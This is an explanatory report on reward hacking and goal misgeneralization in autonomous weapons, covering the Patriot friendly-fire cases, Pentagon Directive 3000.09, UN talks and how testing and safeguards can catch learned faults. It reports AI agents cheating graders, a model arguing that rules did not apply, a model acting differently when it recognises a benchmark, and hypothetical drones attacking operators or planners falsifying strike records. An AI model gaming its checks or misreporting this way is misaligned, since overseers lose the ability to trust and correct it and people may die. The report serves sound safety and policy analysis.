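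In a second experiment, they rewarded the model for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. Before 92% of its harmful answers, its reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv, an improvised knife, was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the same model without the constitution. A planner rewarded for strikes but given a rule against striking medics could similarly learn to class an ambulance near soldiers as a troop carrier. But rules and safeguards around a model can help a great deal. OpenAI found that its standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the kind of test that led to the break-in.

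The evidence from long tasks applies only to planning. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of programming jobs that run for hours, found that several attempts at cheating took more than 30 steps, and that cheating used 5% to 45% as much text as honest work required. None of the attempts earned any reward. An attack drone may be in the air for minutes. Its flight policy might make 50 decisions a second, but each is a small movement of the controls, which leaves no opportunity to search for another way to score.

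AI agents also use larger models than many weapons do. Drones like those in Ukraine often run a small vision model on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. Such a model cannot read a grader's source code or work out how to satisfy the grader with an empty file. This difference may not last, since the models on board Scout AI's vehicles had around 10 billion parameters.

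The biggest difference between Thaman's agents and a drone is that the agents could open the program that checked their work. A drone in flight usually has no score, because its training is over. During training, its policy can act only through the simulated aircraft, so it can exploit flaws in the simulator but cannot edit the results.

A planning agent might be able to falsify the records used to judge it. If a headquarters judged its planner by how many targets the database listed as destroyed, and let the planner update the database from drone footage, the easiest way for the planner to score well would be to record doubtful strikes as successes. The drones would behave normally, but a military column would later drive past intact missile launchers that its maps showed as destroyed.

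## Are these failures really different from ordinary malfunction?

Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization are easy to distinguish from a hardware fault, such as a cracked camera, but much harder to distinguish from an older kind of software accident in which every part works and the program meets requirements that are wrong.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has studied software accidents since the 1980s, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that coding mistakes cause few of them. More often, the software did what its requirements specified, but the people who wrote the requirements had overlooked a situation or misunderstood the machine the software controlled.

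One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, the probe's legs jolted its touchdown sensors when the legs unfolded, and the software treated the jolt as a landing and shut off the engines while the probe was still about 40 metres up. Engineers knew that the sensors could give a false signal at that moment, but the software's requirements did not mention it.

This argument extends easily to learned weapons because a reward is also a kind of requirement. The imagined drone that silenced radars did what its developers had specified. The simulator that placed generator trucks beside every launcher described the world incompletely, much like requirements that left out a false signal. On this view, AI researchers have given new names to a problem that safety engineers have worked on for decades.

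Leveson's method of hazard analysis also applies regardless of how a fault arose. It starts with losses that nobody will accept, such as the death of friendly troops. Analysts list the actions that could lead to those losses, then look for ways to prevent each one. A drone that fires without approval is dangerous whether a programmer made a typing error or training produced a bad policy, and a separate lock on the weapons can stop it in both cases.

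### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Its computer classified aircraft and missiles using rules that engineers had written, so machine learning played no part.

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base, killing both crew members. According to a summary of the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado's descent matched the computer's criteria for such missiles, and the aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its transponder had failed. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

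The inquiry found that the criteria were too broad. Engineers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq might have. The inquiry also criticised the soldiers' training, which had not prepared them to spot false alarms, and the battery's poor communications with its headquarters.

On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. US Central Command concluded that the system had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. In a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed unreliable identification equipment, poor information sharing between air-defence units, and largely automatic operation suited to heavy missile attacks. Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past more than 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare error was likely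 to kill somebody.

In the Tornado case, only the aircraft's transponder seems to have broken. The Patriot's computer correctly applied its criteria to an aircraft that met them, so "malfunction" is a poor word for what the Patriot did, and Leveson's kind of explanation fits it well. If gaming and misgeneralization are a separate category, they have to differ from the Patriot's failure as well as from the cracked camera.

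### Four possible differences

There are four arguments for treating these failures as different from ordinary malfunction. No part of the weapon is broken, and every copy of it has the same fault. Training found the behaviour by search, so nobody wrote it. A more capable system can also do more harm with it.

The absence of a broken part separates these failures from the cracked camera but not from the Patriot, or from the Mars probe.

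The shared fault matters in practice because spare drones don't protect against it. Suppose an air force sends 100 drones on a mission, and each has a 1% chance that its camera fails. On average one drone fails, and the other 99 can make up for it. Now suppose the cameras never fail, but every drone has learned the same shortcut, which leads to the wrong target on 1% of missions. The average is still one failure per mission, but now all 100 drones attack the wrong target on one mission in 100, and nothing goes wrong on the other 99.

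However, all software has this property. Every Patriot running the same program had the same broad criteria. Even programs written separately can share faults. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write software to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, then ran each program on a million test cases. Different programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance.

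A bigger difference is that learned policies are found by search rather than written by hand. The people investigating the Tornado's loss could read the Patriot's criteria, see that they were too broad and recommend narrower ones. Nobody can look up the equivalent line in a learned policy, so investigators have to experiment on it, as Langosco and colleagues did when they let their agent run through the wall to find out what goal it had learned. Repair is also less predictable, because changing the reward means training again, and the new policy may exploit a different loophole.

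Search also makes a policy more likely to use a loophole once it has found one. A flaw in a handwritten program that causes a wrong action in one mission out of 100,000 will keep causing it at about that rate until somebody fixes the flaw or conditions change. A policy in training might at first kill its operator just as rarely. But if the attack raises its score, training makes the same choices more frequent, and the finished policy might make them every time.

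As a safety engineer could point out, people do write the reward, and large handwritten programs also do things nobody foresaw. But when a programmer forgets a case, there is usually no training process afterwards that searches for forgotten cases and rewards the program for exploiting them.

### Does a more capable system do more harm?

The best-known evidence that greater ability makes gaming worse comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents with deliberately flawed rewards on simulated tasks such as controlling traffic and managing blood sugar. They made the agents more capable, for example by using larger networks or training them for longer. The more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and scored lower on the true one.

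In one task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. Pan and colleagues wanted short journey times for everyone, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car before it joined, so that traffic already on the motorway never had to slow down. Stopping can raise the average speed. If ten cars all slow to 20 metres per second when one of them merges, their average speed is 20. If that car stops and the other nine continue at 30, the average is 27, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

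Hadshar (2023) points out in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* that the gap between the intended goal and the rewarded one sometimes appeared very suddenly in these experiments, which could make such problems hard to anticipate. An air force might test a small flight policy, find that it behaves well, and install a larger one trained on the same reward, but the tests would be poor evidence of how the larger policy would behave.

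The motorway agents also differ from the Patriot in how greater ability affects the failure. A faster Patriot missile would have hit the Tornado more reliably, so greater ability can also increase the harm from a mistake in written criteria. But a better missile would not have changed which aircraft met those criteria. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the larger network failed in a way that the smaller one did not.

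Later results are mixed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), trained language models of different sizes to maximize their scores from an imperfect automatic judge. The gap between the judge's scores and the scores the researchers treated as correct was about the same for larger models as for smaller ones. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated, while the older and weaker DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated most often. In Li and colleagues' simulated dogfights, the agents that rammed their opponents were the badly trained ones. Greater ability can make gaming worse, but how developers train a system seems to matter at least as much.

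There is less evidence about goal misgeneralization. A drone that flies better does more damage when it heads for the wrong target, but that is about the harm from each failure, not how often failures happen.

### Patriot, radar and the imagined drone

The table shows how the four tests apply to the Patriot that shot down the Tornado, to a radar recogniser that relies on the ground around a vehicle, and to the drone in Colonel Hamilton's story.

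| Test | Patriot | Radar recogniser | Hamilton's drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No part of the weapon is broken | Yes, though the Tornado's transponder had probably failed | Yes | Yes |
| Search found the behaviour | No, engineers wrote the criteria | Yes | Yes |
| Every copy shares it | Yes | Yes, if the copies have the same weights | Yes |
| A more capable system can do more harm with it | Partly, because a better missile hits more friendly aircraft | Partly, because a better drone would carry its errors further | Yes |

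The only clear difference between the Patriot's failure and that of Hamilton's drone is that the drone's fault came from the search carried out in training. Training also produced the recogniser's fault, so search does not distinguish the drone from the recogniser.

The two kinds of failure differ in whether the system still has the ability it needs. The recognisers in Shaya's tests mostly lost that ability in new settings. The drone Hamilton described kept it, and a longer-range missile would only have made it easier for the drone to kill its operator.

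There are therefore two distinctions to make, and people who argue about "malfunction" often have only one of them in mind. The first is between behaviour that somebody wrote and behaviour the system learned in training, which affects how investigators look for the cause. The second is between a system that cannot do the task and one that can but does something else, which affects whether better components will help. Gaming and goal misgeneralization involve learned behaviour in a system that can do the task but does something else, though the only weapon in the table that clearly fits this description is imaginary.

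### What writers on weapons claim

Some writers on autonomous weapons treat these failures as separate risks. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) list reward hacking, goal misgeneralization and specification gaming, along with six other problems such as opaque decisions and resistance to being shut down. They argue that diplomats at the United Nations have too much confidence in testing and human control.

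They support each of the three with an invented scenario. For reward hacking, they imagine a system that has to reduce enemy activity, as measured by the sound of gunfire, and starts attacking building sites and fireworks. This is a good illustration, because these attacks clearly improve the measure without reducing enemy activity. Their example of goal misgeneralization is a surveillance drone that follows aid convoys instead of enemy forces. But they do not say what in its training made convoys look like the right target, so the drone's recogniser could just as well be making ordinary mistakes.

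The scenario for specification gaming is the weakest. In it, a weapon learns to attack the enemy's supply network and eventually bombs bridges and power plants. The weapon exploits no obvious loophole, and human commanders have often chosen such targets to disrupt supplies. Colijn and Podar cite general AI research for the three failures, not a case involving a weapon. That research shows that the mechanisms exist, but it isn't enough to support their confident conclusion that nobody can reliably control these weapons.

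Simmons-Edler and colleagues also want special rules for weapons that use AI, but they use different criteria to decide which systems the rules should cover. A system must depend on machine learning in a way that brings particular risks, such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably, getting worse after deployment or failing in unfamiliar places. It must also contribute to decisions about lethal force, with some autonomy.

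Neither criterion mentions a wrong goal or a badly chosen reward. They list "misaligned escalation" among the failures but do not develop the idea. They do defend a distinction between weapons with learned components and older ones such as the Harpy, which amounts to separating behaviour found in training from behaviour written by programmers. Hamilton's drone and the fogbound drone would both qualify for extra oversight, and regulators would not have to decide which of them was misaligned. This is probably an advantage, since that question can be hard to answer even with the training data.

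Their main technical worry is brittleness, a rapid loss of performance when conditions differ from those in training, even in ways a person would consider irrelevant. They give an example of how testing can contribute. Developers train a weapon on many kinds of terrain but check and adjust it only in temperate Europe. Each adjustment makes it fit Europe a little better, and it may end up performing badly in the tropics, even though its original training included them.

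Sceptics can go further and argue that these failures are all just brittleness. Raji and colleagues argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that AI policy debates too often assume that the systems work, when many of those in use do not. Missy Cummings made a similar complaint about the AlphaDogfight winner, which never had to tell a combatant from a civilian. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes a remark that is also about reliability rather than goals, that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use any of these systems that way.

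The sceptics have a good case on goal misgeneralization. Hadshar found strong evidence of specification gaming in AI systems in general, but described the examples of goal misgeneralization as sparse, open to interpretation and harmless in themselves. One of her interviewees said it can be a matter of judgement whether a language model's false statements are gaming or a lack of ability. The learned components known to be in fielded weapons are mostly recognition systems, and brittleness explains most of the failures researchers have measured in such systems.

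Still, the two explanations predict different mistakes. A recogniser that is simply less accurate in a new region should make scattered errors, while one that has learned to detect concrete pads instead of launchers should keep making the same error. An enemy could exploit that repeated error by parking civilian buses on pads or moving launchers off them. Investigators could check a list of strikes for this pattern without having to decide whether the recogniser has a goal.

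### What the Pentagon counts as a failure

The main American policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines failure as any loss of intended function, or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". This is broader than malfunction, which the directive lists as one possible cause of failure, along with human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the list repeats the one in the previous directive, from 2012.

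The list does not include a wrongly specified reward, but it is explicitly incomplete, and "human error" could cover one. The phrase "intended or designed" also helps, because a system that falls short on either count qualifies. The drone that silenced radars performed as its developers had designed it to, but not as they intended. The word "inability" fits less well, because that drone was able to destroy the sites. A lawyer could probably make the definition cover the drone, but whoever wrote the definition seems to have had in mind weapons that lose an ability rather than weapons that use it in the wrong way.

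The directive's other important term, "unintended engagement", means using force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The 2012 wording, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, covered only force that resulted in damage. The current wording drops that condition, so a missile that narrowly misses a hospital also counts.

This definition depends on the outcome, so it applies whether the cause was a crossed wire, a written rule or a learned policy. The strike on the hospital's generator trucks, the attack on Hamilton's operator and the loss of the Tornado are all unintended engagements. But two of the clearest examples of gaming are not. The drone that turns away once a radar goes quiet has used no force, and the drone that bombs the same repaired runway every day has hit a target its commanders approved.

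That gap matters because the Department of Defense explains "minimizing" failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives. The people who judge the mission would have to recognize gaming that wastes a weapon as a failure to meet those objectives. They might miss it if they use the same flawed measure as the people who trained the drone.

Several of the directive's testing requirements apply to learned behaviour. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through realistic tests, including "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which is the directive's closest reference to either failure. Testers must also confirm that AI components are robust "according to design requirements". Leveson's objection applies here, since a weapon can fully meet requirements that are themselves flawed.

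Testers must also check that developers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new input data. That would help with the drone that attacks generator trucks but not with the one that silences radars, because new data cannot correct a wrong reward.

Another rule requires a weapon to stop, or to request operator input, if it cannot complete an attack in line with the commander's intentions. This works for limits that software can check, such as a map boundary or a time limit. But the drone heading for the hospital detects nothing wrong, so it does not stop or request input.

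Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before they enter service. Jack Shanahan, who expected the Pentagon's review to catch anything like Hamilton's drone, may have been thinking of this process. But it does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, which the Department of Defense defines as weapons *intended* to attack only targets that an operator has selected. If the designers of Hamilton's drone had intended it to wait for a "go" before every attack, it could have counted as semi-autonomous and skipped the senior review, even if its policy had learned to attack without one. The ordinary testing rules would still have applied. The process also exempts supervised systems that defend occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks, which seems to include a Patriot battery guarding an airfield.

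All of this wording dates from January 2023 and may no longer be in force. In a memorandum on 5 June 2026, the president ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego warned the defence secretary in a letter that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) also feared that adversaries might provoke such incidents to turn America's allies against hosting its forces. None of the letter's six questions is about how developers choose a weapon's reward or training data.

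A written rule also does not guarantee that developers follow it. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow its own AI guidelines. The projects the watchdog surveyed included target-recognition software.

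## Can testing find these failures before a weapon is used?

Testing can find many of these failures, but only if the testers change something that stayed the same throughout training. They have to change the scenes to expose a shortcut or a wrong goal, and they usually have to change how they score the weapon's performance to expose specification gaming.

### What a held-out test misses

Colijn and Podar describe the most common test of a learned component, in which developers split one dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other. If launchers stand on concrete pads in the training part, they also stand on pads in the test part, so a recogniser that detects pads instead of launchers will pass. Shaya's radar networks did very well on held-out images from familiar scenes but badly in new scenes, and the held-out test gave no sign of this weakness.

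A held-out test also uses the same specification as training. The drone that silences radars would score highly on new simulated missions because it would still earn a point each time a radar went quiet. If analysts had labelled decoys as launchers in both the training and test images, a recogniser that identified decoys as launchers would be marked correct.

The table shows whether other tests would expose that drone and the one that attacks generator trucks.

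| Test | Drone that silences radars | Drone that attacks generator trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out missions from the same simulator | No | No |
| Removing the launcher or the trucks from the scene | Unlikely | Yes |
| Missions in places absent from training | Not if the score stays the same | Yes, if some launchers there have no trucks |
| Separating launchers from trucks on purpose | No | Yes, but somebody has to suspect the trucks |
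| Counting destroyed launchers | Yes | Not while trucks and launchers stay together |
| Experts watching the highest-scoring missions | Yes | Perhaps, if they notice where it aims |

### Changing the scenes

Blanking out the vehicles, as in Shaya's experiments, takes the least work of these tests, and testers can do it with a separate network before the recogniser is finished. If that network scores far above chance on the blanked pictures, a recogniser's good score on the original pictures is weak evidence that it relies on the vehicles. Shaya recommends publishing "background only" and "target only" scores next to every accuracy figure.

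If testers blank out each vehicle by cutting closely around it, a bus leaves a bigger hole than a car, and a network can learn to tell them apart by the size of the hole. Shaya therefore blanked out a square of the same size for every vehicle in a dataset, and adjusted the contrast using only the pixels that remained visible.

Testers can learn what a finished recogniser relies on by hiding parts of its input or by using software that highlights the pixels with the most influence on its answer. Shaya cites a study by Heiligers and Huizing in which such highlighting showed that a network with 97.6% accuracy relied on the ground for six of ten vehicle types. Neither method is much help when the shortcut is on the vehicle itself. For example, if every captured launcher in the pictures has the same museum paint, a recogniser that has learned the paint will still get an excellent score when tested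 on the target alone.

Testing in new places and seasons can reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to look for. If launchers in the new region stand on grass, a recogniser that looks for pads will fail there. But the test will miss a shortcut that works in both regions. A poor result also doesn't prove that the recogniser used a shortcut, because trees that block the radar beam can lower accuracy too.

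Passing a test in one new setting is weak evidence that a weapon will work in another. When Shaya trained networks on images taken at 30 degrees below the horizontal, they got 71% right at 45 degrees but only 30% at 60. An army that tested only at 45 degrees would have missed the failure at 60. The places that matter most may also be behind enemy lines, where developers can't test, and a test in snow has to wait for winter. Once developers adjust the weapon to do better in a new place, testing there no longer shows how it handles unfamiliar settings. This is how the weapon that Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine ends up fitted to temperate Europe.

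When testers suspect a coincidence, they can design a test in which it doesn't hold, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. In the example with concrete pads, a held-out test could easily show nothing wrong. But if the army photographed 100 launchers on grass and 100 buses on pads, a recogniser that had learned the pad rule would get all 200 wrong.

The difficulty is knowing what to suspect. Ten yes-or-no features of a scene, such as a pad, a fence or snow, can occur in 1,024 combinations. Testers don't need to try them all, because setting each feature by a separate coin toss breaks every coincidence on their list at once. But nobody would have listed the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs. As Colijn and Podar write, "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". This is a strong objection to relying on a list of suspected faults, but a weaker one to testing in new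 places.

### Changing the score

Testers can detect specification gaming by judging a system on a measure that was not used in training. Suppose the radar-silencing drone flies 100 test missions and the radar goes quiet on 95 of them. The drone scores well on its training measure, but an analyst who counts wrecked launchers will find none and can identify the fault on the first day.

The second measure has to be closer to the weapon's real purpose, and its errors must have different causes from those of the first. Counting the enemy bombers that take off the next morning would expose the drone that hits the same repaired runway every day, but counting bomb craters would not. If the analysts who mislabelled the decoys also prepare the test, their mistake will be in both the training data and the test. The measure also stops being independent once developers train the weapon to do well on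 it.

Testers who use only the original simulator cannot detect the drone that attacks generator trucks, whatever measure of damage they choose, because every simulated strike on the trucks also destroys the launcher. A test programme therefore needs new scenes as well as new ways of scoring.

Engineers can also look for these failures before anyone builds the weapon, by training a batch of throwaway policies on the proposed reward and having pilots watch the missions that scored highest. At least some of these policies should be larger than the planned one, since Pan and colleagues' bigger networks learned a trick in a motorway task that the smaller ones missed. If the pilots reject the missions, the reward needs revising. Once a policy is finished, engineers can search for situations in which it does something the pilots reject, much as Abdel Sadek and colleagues' training method searched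 for situations with high regret.

A search like this can find loopholes that nobody had thought of. It can't find a loophole that exists only outside the simulator, and it depends on the experts' judgement. Pilots might approve a clean strike on a runway without asking how many times the drone had hit it before. They might also reject a good tactic because it looks strange. People still disagree about the head-on attacks at AlphaDogfight.

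### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a drone does something harmful in one mission out of 1,000, and nobody knows what sets it off. If the chance of harm on each mission is $p$, the chance that $n$ missions all go well is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 300$, this is about 0.74. So 300 trials would miss the problem about 74% of the time.

To rule out a rate of one harmful mission in 1,000 with 95% confidence, testers need about 3,000 trial missions without a single harmful one. A drone with that rate would complete $n$ missions with no harmful ones with probability $0.999^n$, which falls to 0.05 at $n \approx 2{,}994$. After 300 clean trials, testers can rule out only rates above about 1%, so an air force that then flew 10,000 missions with the drone might still see nearly 100 harmful ones.

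Even for a cheap weapon, 3,000 live trials is a lot. By CSIS's count, Russia launched fewer Molniya-2 drones than that in all of September 2025. A simulator can easily run 3,000 missions, but the results only show how the policy performs in that simulator. If the policy learned to exploit a bug there, more missions in the same simulator will only confirm how well the exploit works. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that governments unsure how their AI weapons will perform may seek out a conflict to test them in.

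Even 3,000 live trials support the calculation only if they resemble a random sample of the missions the weapon will fly. If the drone always attacks the wrong vehicle in snow but the army tests it only in summer, even 30,000 successful trials would not reveal the fault. Repeated flights over the same range in the same week also provide less evidence than the same number of flights in varied conditions, because they share ground, weather and targets.

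War changes the conditions too. Colijn and Podar give the example of an army that changes its uniforms, which makes a recogniser trained on the old ones less accurate. An enemy can also change the conditions deliberately, so the drone's failure rate is not fixed. If the drone attacks buses on concrete pads and such buses are rare, the fault may appear once in 1,000 missions until the enemy discovers it and parks a bus on every pad.

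A change to the drone also makes the old trials less useful. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to go through testing again if machine learning changes its operating state. A planner built on a language model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut much less often when its prompt mentioned a benchmark, and an exercise with the wrong date or an implausible enemy could have a similar effect.

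These limits are a good reason to run trials in conditions where faults are likely. If buses on pads appear in one mission out of 1,000, then 300 ordinary missions will probably include none, but ten missions built around such buses would almost certainly reveal the drone's fault. Targeted trials do not give a failure rate for ordinary use, however, so testers need both targeted and ordinary trials.

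### Safeguards that work without finding the fault

Some design measures limit the harm from a bad policy even if nobody knows what is wrong with it. All of them make the weapon less useful in some situations, and jamming makes most of those drawbacks worse.

A release lock outside the learned part of the weapon, like the one in the invented mission, removes the reward for attacking the operator. Its software is short enough for engineers to check every line, which they cannot do with a neural network. The lock can also require an approval code that matches the proposed target. It does not help if the recogniser labels a bus as a launcher and the operator approves it as a target.

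The lock slows the weapon down because somebody has to look at each target and answer. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and a swarm of incoming drones may leave much less time for each one. If jamming blocks the approval, the lock stays shut. An army can avoid this by loading approvals before take-off, but they may be out of date when the drone arrives.

**Limits on area and time.** Another simple program can forbid attacks outside a box on the map or after a certain time. In the example of the hospital with two generator trucks, a box reaching two kilometres from the missile site would have protected the hospital, which was a few kilometres away, but not a bus inside the box.

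Limiting the drone to a fixed area makes mobile targets harder to attack. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres per hour can leave a circle with a two-kilometre radius in three minutes, and an enemy who works out the size of the permitted area can plan around it. The drone also needs to know its own position to stay within the area. If jamming blocks satellite navigation, it must either give up the attack or estimate its position from its own movements, and the estimate gets worse as it flies. False navigation signals are more dangerous because they could shift the whole permitted area onto a town without the drone detecting a problem.

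The drone has permission to attack only while it has a live link to its operator. The operator's station sends it a coded signal every second or so, and the lock closes if several in a row fail to arrive. People can then stop an attack when they see that something is wrong, and a drone that has lost contact cannot keep choosing targets by itself.

This measure has the most serious drawbacks under jamming. Suppose an army sends 100 drones and jamming cuts off 60 of them before they attack. Only 40 can fire, so jamming has weakened the attack as much as shooting down 60 would have. The 60 also need a safe fallback, such as flying home or destroying themselves over empty ground. The radio signals that maintain the link can also reveal the operator's position.

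Armies at war have strong reasons to do without this rule, and Russia's later V2Us flew with no link. The Molniya is a compromise in which the operator chooses the target and the drone can finish the attack if it loses the link. A person has at least seen the target, and the drone has only seconds to go wrong, but once the link is lost nobody can call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up.

These measures limit harm to people and places that the weapon should not hit, which is the more urgent problem. They do nothing to stop a drone from wasting its weapons on silent radars or a repaired runway, so the army has to find out for itself that such a drone is useless.

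### What the UN talks and US rules require

Countries discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 writing elements of a possible agreement. Its draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025), has one line on how to test, under which states should carry out "testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations" of a weapon's use, so that people understand what it can do and what effects to expect.

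The draft does not name specification gaming or wrong learned goals. The closest it comes is a request to prevent "unintended bias, including bias in data sets", which could cover training data in which launchers always stand on pads, but not a badly chosen reward. A broader rule prohibits using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. That rule could cover either failure, but only if someone first found the fault, or at least admitted that the tests were too narrow to find it.

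The draft is stronger on safeguards. It lists limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and ways to deactivate the weapon. It also calls on states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters through machine learning during use. That would not prevent the failures of the two imagined drones in the table, because both had finished learning before they took off.

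Campaigners thought the part on testing was too weak. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on these weapons, urged caution about relying on "realistic simulations". Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the experts had deleted an earlier demand for effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". A duty to explain a weapon's effects would have given armies a reason to find out what their recognisers rely on.

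UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists further drafts from June, July and September before the final report, which the experts adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. In a United Nations transcript of preparations for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the report covered measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and its likely effects in different circumstances. His summary did not mention specification gaming or learned goals. Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute.

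The final report's definition of an autonomous weapon creates a problem for testers. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the definition covers any combination of weapons and components "operating together". In a military network, the sensor that spots a target and the software that checks it may change from one attack to the next, so testers can't necessarily know in advance which combination will be the weapon, and they can't test every combination. The US Air Force's experimental recogniser failed in a trial that introduced a new sensor, among other changes.

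In November, the treaty's members met to decide what to do with the report. *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 128 states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead. They left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026). The UN process has therefore produced no binding rule on testing, though its members still have time to write one that covers rewards.

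US Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing, but it doesn't name specification gaming or goal misgeneralization, and it leaves testers to decide what to look for. Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote in 2025 that certification procedures for military systems in general were still based on conventional weapons and gave little guidance on how to measure AI performance.

Outside reviewers may have trouble finding these failures. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said just before the experts adopted their report that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data. Armies have obvious reasons to keep both secret. A reviewer who had only the finished image recogniser could still blank out parts of its pictures and try it in new places, but would have to guess which coincidences in the training data to test for. A reviewer of a drone's flight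 policy who never saw the reward function would have to work out from the drone's behaviour what its developers had rewarded.
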